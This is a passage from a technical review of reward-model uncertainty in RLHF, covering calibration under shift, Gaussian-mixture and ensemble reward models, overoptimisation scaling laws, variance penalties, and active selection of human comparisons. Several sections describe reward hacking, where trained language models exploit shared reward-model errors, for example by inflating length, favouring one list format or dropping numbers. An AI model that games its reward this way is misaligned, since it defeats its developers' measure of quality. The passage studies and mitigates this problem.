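Suppose, on a shorter scale from 1 to 3, that response A gets ratings of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and response B gets them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A then has the higher rating 55% of the time and B 16% of the time. The remaining 29% are ties, which the formula counts for neither side. The two predictions therefore don't add up to 100%, and a developer who wants calibrated preferences has to decide how to handle the ties.

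The spread of a reward model's ratings can represent disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model can fit this exactly by always rating A at 5 and rating B at 1 with probability 60% and at 9 with probability 40%. It can fit the same data equally well by always rating B at 5 and splitting A's ratings instead. A wide distribution is therefore a sign of aleatoric uncertainty about the comparison, but the comparison alone doesn't show which response people disagree about.

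The researchers address this with a second kind of label. Annotators, some of them AI systems whose labels are corrected by hand, mark responses as good, normal or bad. Training then moves the ratings towards 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. These labels also fix the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined, so scores for different prompts can be compared.

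On RewardBench, the ECE for predicting the three quality levels was 26.7 points for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6 after training on comparisons and 5.2 with the quality labels added. The last model had an advantage because it was trained on such levels. Its accuracy at choosing between two responses fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench, although it rose slightly on two other benchmarks. The result is good evidence that quality labels improve absolute scores, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the preference probabilities are.

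#### A mixture of Gaussians

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a reward model that has no connection with the PRISM dataset of ratings from 75 countries. It has eight experts on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters, and each expert outputs a mean and a standard deviation for a response. In the first stage, the experts train on comparisons with the mean–variance formula. If an expert gives a pair a high variance, the prediction moves towards 50% and the expert learns less from that pair, which leaves it free to specialise in others. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and a router learns from the prompt how much weight $\pi_k$ each one should get:

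$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sum_k\sum_l \pi_k\,\pi_l\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y^+)-\mu_l(y^-)}{\sqrt{s_k(y^+)^2+s_l(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Most terms compare one expert's score for the first response with a different expert's score for the second. But the first stage uses only differences between scores from the same expert, so each expert's scores include an arbitrary constant. The comparisons between different experts therefore depend partly on these constants.

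The new model averaged 79.1% accuracy on the HelpSteer2 test set, compared with 76.3% for a single Bradley–Terry model and 78.3% for MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that also receives information about the context. On RewardBench, the new model scored 91.8% and MiCRo 90.2%.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the experts' means as people's different preferences and the variances as epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* classes mean–variance models as aleatoric, which seems more accurate here because the variance grows when labels conflict, and more conflicting labels would not reduce it. As evidence for their interpretation, Zhou and colleagues report that average uncertainty was 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, which resembles the training data. The variance may therefore respond to unfamiliar text, but the model was also considerably more accurate on RewardBench, so the comparison doesn't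 show that the variance is higher where the model makes more mistakes. A calibration curve for each dataset would test this more directly.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of calibration under changed conditions in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took one English reward model for summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

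| Translated text | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Changing the responses did more harm than changing the prompts. The researchers also replaced, added or deleted random words. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. This result is not very reassuring, because predictions close to 50% are easy to calibrate and the original labels may no longer apply to scrambled text. The mild changes matter more for pooling, because a new task usually resembles the old ones enough for the model to remain confident.

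Reward models for reasoning have a similar problem. A *process reward model* estimates, after each step of a solution, the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that such models consistently overestimate this probability. The errors are larger when weaker language models write the solutions, and also on AIME24-25, a set of harder mathematics problems. They come from a form of hidden context. The chance of finishing correctly depends on which language model continues the solution, but the reward model gives the same estimate for all of them. With the paper's own calibration method, the errors averaged roughly zero, while the standard methods it was compared with did poorly on AIME24-25.

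#### Correcting a new task with a few labels

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every reward gap by a constant T chosen to minimise the logarithmic loss on labelled examples. *Platt scaling* multiplies the gap g by a constant a and adds a constant b, giving $\sigma(a\,g+b)$. In a reward model, b should be zero, because swapping the two responses must turn a 70% preference into a 30% one. Neither method changes which response scores higher, as long as a is positive.

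A correction that works on one task can fail on another. In the earlier example, a T of about 0.39 turns the 70% predictions for programs into the correct 90%. The same T also turns the 70% predictions for letters into 90%, but the true share there is 50%, so the error doubles from 20 to 40 points.

Afrin and Shihab tested such transfers with language models as judges, each of which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. They used 13 judges and 40 questions from each of eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summaries. In each of 1,176 transfers, they fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another.

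They also checked whether a developer could predict failure from the difference in average accuracy between the two domains. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different language model wrote the answers. Unlabelled data can't predict failure either without further assumptions. Suppose two tasks have identical prompts, responses and scores, but people choose the first response 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any single prediction is at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

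Labels from the new domain helped much more. Platt scaling fitted on another domain had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new domain. Part of that difference may be because temperature scaling has one parameter and Platt scaling has two. Each test used only 24 questions, most of the judges were small, and they rated correctness rather than predicting preferences, so the exact figures may not carry over to reward models.

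Sixteen labels also leave the temperature uncertain. If every reward gap is 2 and the model is well calibrated, so that the true value of 1/T is 1, the estimate of 1/T has a standard error of about 0.4. The predicted probability for that gap would be 77% if the estimate were one standard error too low and 94% if it were one standard error too high. A developer with many past tasks could use partial pooling, treating their temperatures as draws from a common population and shrinking the new estimate towards the average.

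## How is that uncertainty used in training and in choosing what to ask people next?

A developer training a language model usually wants it to avoid responses with uncertain reward scores, but often wants to ask people about those same responses next.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, so picking the highest-scoring response favours overestimated responses as well as good ones. Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring response out of 16 then has an average score of 2.5, but its average true reward is 1.25.

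The shrinkage formula corrects for this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that it gives a response's expected true reward if rewards and errors are independent and normal, and the errors average zero. τ² is the variance of true rewards between responses, and V is the variance of the reward model's error. Shrinkage lowers high scores, but it can change their order only if some are more certain than others. Suppose response A scores 1.6 ± 0.2 and response B scores 2.0 ± 1.0. If μ is 0 and τ is 1, shrinkage gives 1.54 for A and 1.0 for B.

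Developers more often subtract a penalty, using r − βu, where u is the uncertainty and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, A gets 1.4 and B gets 1.0, so A again ranks higher.

The two corrections have different justifications. If 1.6 and 2.0 are posterior means from a correct model, they are already shrunk by the right amount. B has the higher expected reward, and about a 65% chance of being the better response if the errors are independent. Using a penalty to choose A instead gives up some expected reward to reduce the risk of a bad response. That makes sense if bad responses are especially harmful, or if the developer doesn't trust the model's prior.

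The penalty also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose the weight on tone is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, and two responses have tone values of 0 and 1. Their rewards then have standard deviations of 0 and 1. If the developer instead sets zero at the second response's tone, the values become −1 and 0 and the standard deviations swap. The reward gap is the same, but the first response now gets the larger penalty.

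One solution is to penalise uncertainty about the gap between each response and a typical response from the original language model. In the earlier programming example, with a τ of 0.5 between languages, the estimated gain from adding comments is 0.85 ± 0.07 in Python and 0.5 ± 0.46 in Bash. If the original model leaves comments out, a β of 1 lowers these gains to 0.78 and 0.04. The system would learn to comment its Python programs but would get almost no extra reward for commenting its Bash scripts.

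### When true quality falls as scores rise

Gao and colleagues found that, in practice, a higher score does not always mean a higher expected reward, although it does under the shrinkage formula. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people so that they could measure the "true" reward of any response. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. As they optimised a language model's responses against a smaller reward model, the true reward first rose and then fell, which is called *overoptimisation*.

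For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original language model's. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = a/2b and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the second term is b log d instead of bd.

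A rare flaw in the reward model is enough to produce such a curve. In the example with normal errors, suppose 1% of responses trigger a flaw that gives them a score of 6, although their true reward is −2. Best-of-4 sampling rarely draws one of these responses, and its average true reward is 0.6. The average rises to 0.8 with 16 responses but falls to −0.6 with 100, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 triggers the flaw.

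More training data reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty for departing from the original language model acted like stopping training early, and it didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from that model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar overoptimisation curve for methods without a separate reward model, and correcting for response length did not remove it.

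#### How far a dataset can take a model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows, and p the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. They prove that the expected improvement in true reward is at most

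$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. With a p of 1%, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 100,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 10 million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about a quarter.

To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The square-root-logarithmic formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The proof, however, treats the true reward of every response as independent, so judging one response gives no information about another, while pooling relies on such information carrying over. The good fit suggests that improvement slows as the formula predicts even when the reward models can generalise,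 at least when all the labels come from one consistent source.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

If only some reward models in an ensemble have a particular flaw, disagreement among the models can reveal it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They compared combining the scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

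A larger reward model again provided the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final true reward over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the average score did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

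Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using real human judgements. They suspected that copies of one pretrained language model were too similar, so they pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and built five reward models on each of these models. When summaries were chosen by best-of-n sampling, an ensemble of reward models built on different pretrained models won 90% of comparisons with the original system's summaries. An ensemble built on the same pretrained model won 87.3%, and a single reward model won 85.3%. A larger reward model judged these comparisons.

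That judge had learned from the same preference data. The researchers found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning when they used a separate language model as the judge. A developer who evaluates a system with a reward model trained on the same judgements may therefore miss the errors that the system has learned to exploit.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. During training for helpfulness, the share of answers in one list format rose to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data had that format. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors.

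Disagreement among reward models can understate their error, as an invented example shows. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of its variance is common to all the models. Five models will typically disagree with a standard deviation of 0.45, but the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.92. With 100 models, the disagreement stays the same and the error falls only to 0.90. A penalty based on disagreement is therefore about half as large as it should be, even with 100 models.

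Researchers disagree about how to combine the scores. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) recommends taking the minimum, while Eisenstein and colleagues generally found it worse than the average. Taking the minimum protects against a flaw if at least one model lacks it, but it also gives a good response a low score if any one model wrongly scores it low.

### How large should the penalty be?

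Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, published in June 2026. They start with a probability distribution over each response's reward and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse one. The adversary pays a cost for changing the distribution, equal to κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice leaves an effective reward of

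$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big]$$

The result approaches the average as κ grows, because the adversary can change almost nothing, and approaches the minimum as κ nears zero, because changes are barely penalized. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2κ), the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

For example, if eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, the average is 1.4.

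| κ | Effective reward | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

With κ = 0.2, the variance penalty gives a value below every model's score. The scores are far from normally distributed, so this simpler formula exaggerates how bad the response could be.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting κ equal to the weight on the usual penalty for departing from the original language model, so that developers have one fewer setting to choose. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. The value of κ can change which response wins. In the example with 1.6 ± 0.2 and 2.0 ± 1.0, the safer response wins only when κ is below 1.2.

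The formula also requires a well-calibrated variance that reflects epistemic uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by 71% through chance alone, even if the models' errors are independent. *RewardUQ* notes that most studies using reward uncertainty estimate it in only one way, without systematic evaluation.

The derivation gets its minus sign by assuming an adversary, so it doesn't establish that developers should be cautious. The assumption is reasonable when optimisation tends to find the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues instead average over the uncertain reward in a standard Bayesian account of reinforcement learning and obtain the opposite sign, μ + σ²/(2κ), which makes uncertain responses more attractive. The paper is theoretical, so experiments are still needed to test whether this value of κ works better than one a developer tunes.

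### Giving uncertain scores less weight

Another June 2026 paper applies uncertainty to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt and converts each response's score r into an *advantage*, (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

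One unreliable score can distort the advantages of all the responses in a group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful response scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. The mean score of the four responses in the group is 9, so the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets 1.66.

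Their method estimates a range for each reward and uses held-out data to adjust the ranges so that about 90% of them contain the recorded rating. It converts the width of each range into a noise variance $N_i$. Subtracting the average noise from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate S of the variance in true rewards. The new advantage is

$$\frac{S}{S+N_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-m}{\sqrt S}$$

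The first factor is the shrinkage weight ω, which is close to zero for very uncertain scores, so the padded response would have little influence on training. But the method still includes the padded response's score of 20 in the mean, so the helpful response stays below the mean and has a negative advantage. Leaving out the unreliable score would lower the mean to 5.3 and give the helpful response a positive advantage.

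Pan and colleagues tested how well their reward model predicted ratings on the half of each test set where its uncertainty was lowest. It explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variance on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best earlier methods. Each method had its own lowest-uncertainty half, so the methods were not all predicting the same ratings.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model. However, their reported experiments measure only how well the method predicts ratings, and they leave broader tests of language-model training to future work. They also warn that the ranges may become unreliable as training moves the responses away from the held-out data, which is when overoptimisation occurs.

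### Expected information gain

Instead of avoiding an uncertain response, a developer can ask people about it. The *expected information gain* of a query is the average amount by which its answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward model. If plausible reward models θ predict probabilities $p_\theta$ for a choice, with an average of $\bar p$, the gain is

$$h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_\theta)\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

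This measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the answer, in bits. In the earlier example, it is 0.53 bits when two equally plausible models predict 90% and 10%. It is zero when both predict 50%, because then no answer can favour one model over the other. A developer who asks about the pairs with predictions closest to 50% could spend the whole budget on pairs where both models predict 50%.

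Asking people to compare responses can also make a penalty for uncertainty unnecessary. The reward gap between the responses that scored 1.6 ± 0.2 and 2.0 ± 1.0 has a standard deviation of 1.02. Ten independent comparisons of these two responses would reduce it to about 0.55.

#### The value of a judgement for other tasks

When tasks are related, a judgement on one is also evidence about the others. Suppose the rewards θ₁ and θ₂ in two tasks are jointly normal, each with variance τ², and have a correlation of ρ. People judge the first task, which gives an estimate with sampling variance V. That estimate has a total variance of τ² + V and a covariance of ρτ² with θ₂. The standard formula for normal distributions subtracts the squared covariance divided by the estimate's variance, so the remaining variance of θ₂ is

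$$\tau^2 - \frac{(\rho\tau^2)^2}{\tau^2+V} = \tau^2\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}\right)$$

As in the earlier rating example, the table uses a τ of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 20 for each rating. All the ratings are on the first task.

| Ratings on first task | Standard deviation, first task | Second task, ρ = 0.8 | Second task, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
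| 4 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 36 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

With a correlation of 0.8, about two ratings on the first task reduce uncertainty about the second as much as one direct rating would. If the correlation is 0.2, no number of ratings on the first task reduces that uncertainty as much as one direct rating.

A good query can therefore be one that informs many tasks at once. If a task has a correlation of 0.8 with each of ten others, a judgement on it reduces the total variance across all eleven tasks by 7.4 times the reduction for that task alone. With correlations of 0.2, the total reduction is only 1.4 times as large.

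These benefits depend on knowing ρ. Suppose a developer assumes a correlation of 0.8 when the true value is 0.2. After 36 ratings on the first task, the model's standard deviation for the second is 6.5, but its typical error is 11.3, worse than the 10 it would have had with no ratings. The developer would then stop asking about the second task too soon and apply too small a penalty to its scores.

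### Experiments on choosing queries

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested query selection on language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They drew prompts at random, had a small language model write 100 responses to each, and compared four ways of choosing two responses for judgement. A reward model built on a much larger language model simulated the human choices.

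The simplest method picked two responses at random. The second, Boltzmann exploration, favoured responses with high scores and ignored uncertainty. The third, infomax, chose the pair for which an ensemble's predictions varied most. The fourth, double Thompson sampling, drew two reward models from the ensemble in turn and took the response each scored highest.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer queries than random selection to reach a high level of performance, and it also beat the other two methods. Infomax can waste queries on pairs of clearly bad responses that the ensemble's models rank differently. Comparing them provides a lot of information, but it will never affect which response the system picks. Double Thompson sampling only asks people to compare responses that at least one plausible reward model ranks first.

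#### A tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 prompts, again with simulated choices. The language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the pair for which predictions varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks, the same criterion as infomax. They updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices.

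This method performed as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as ordinary training did with 200,000. According to the paper, earlier studies of active selection reported gains of two to five times.

Only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing better queries. In the ordinary method, the original language model wrote all the responses in the training data, whereas in the new one the language model kept improving, so people would compare increasingly good responses. This may also explain why infomax worked well here, since fewer of the pairs it chose would have been two bad responses. The researchers also added a small constant to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing during continuous updates.

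The fairest test of query selection is a comparison with a version that also updated continuously but picked two of the 16 responses at random. That version did much better than ordinary training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further. The tenfold figure therefore combines the benefits of continuous updating and choosing pairs by uncertainty.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with ordinary training. That projection is much less certain than the tenfold result, because it extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they used for ordinary training.

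Both studies used simulated choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and came from a single reward function. Real annotators disagree, get tired and share biases. If an ensemble treats lasting disagreement between people as a lack of data, it could keep selecting pairs that more judgements won't settle.

#### A null result

Selection by uncertainty doesn't always help. In the experiment by Gleave and Irving described earlier, it was no better than random selection, possibly because the copies in their ensemble were too similar. The DeepMind teams' later results could also have been better because their experiments were designed differently. Gleave and Irving selected from existing comparisons and measured the reward model's accuracy, while the DeepMind teams chose among newly written responses and measured how often people would prefer the system's output. An ensemble could improve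 the choice of the best response without making the reward model more accurate on average. A developer can check whether selection helps by collecting some judgements at random and comparing systems trained on equal numbers of random and selected judgements.

The DeepMind experiments also don't test the value of judgements across tasks. In both experiments, the algorithm chose which responses to compare but not which prompts to ask about. Asghari and colleagues suggest choosing prompts as a next step, which would let a developer direct questions to the tasks most informative about the others.
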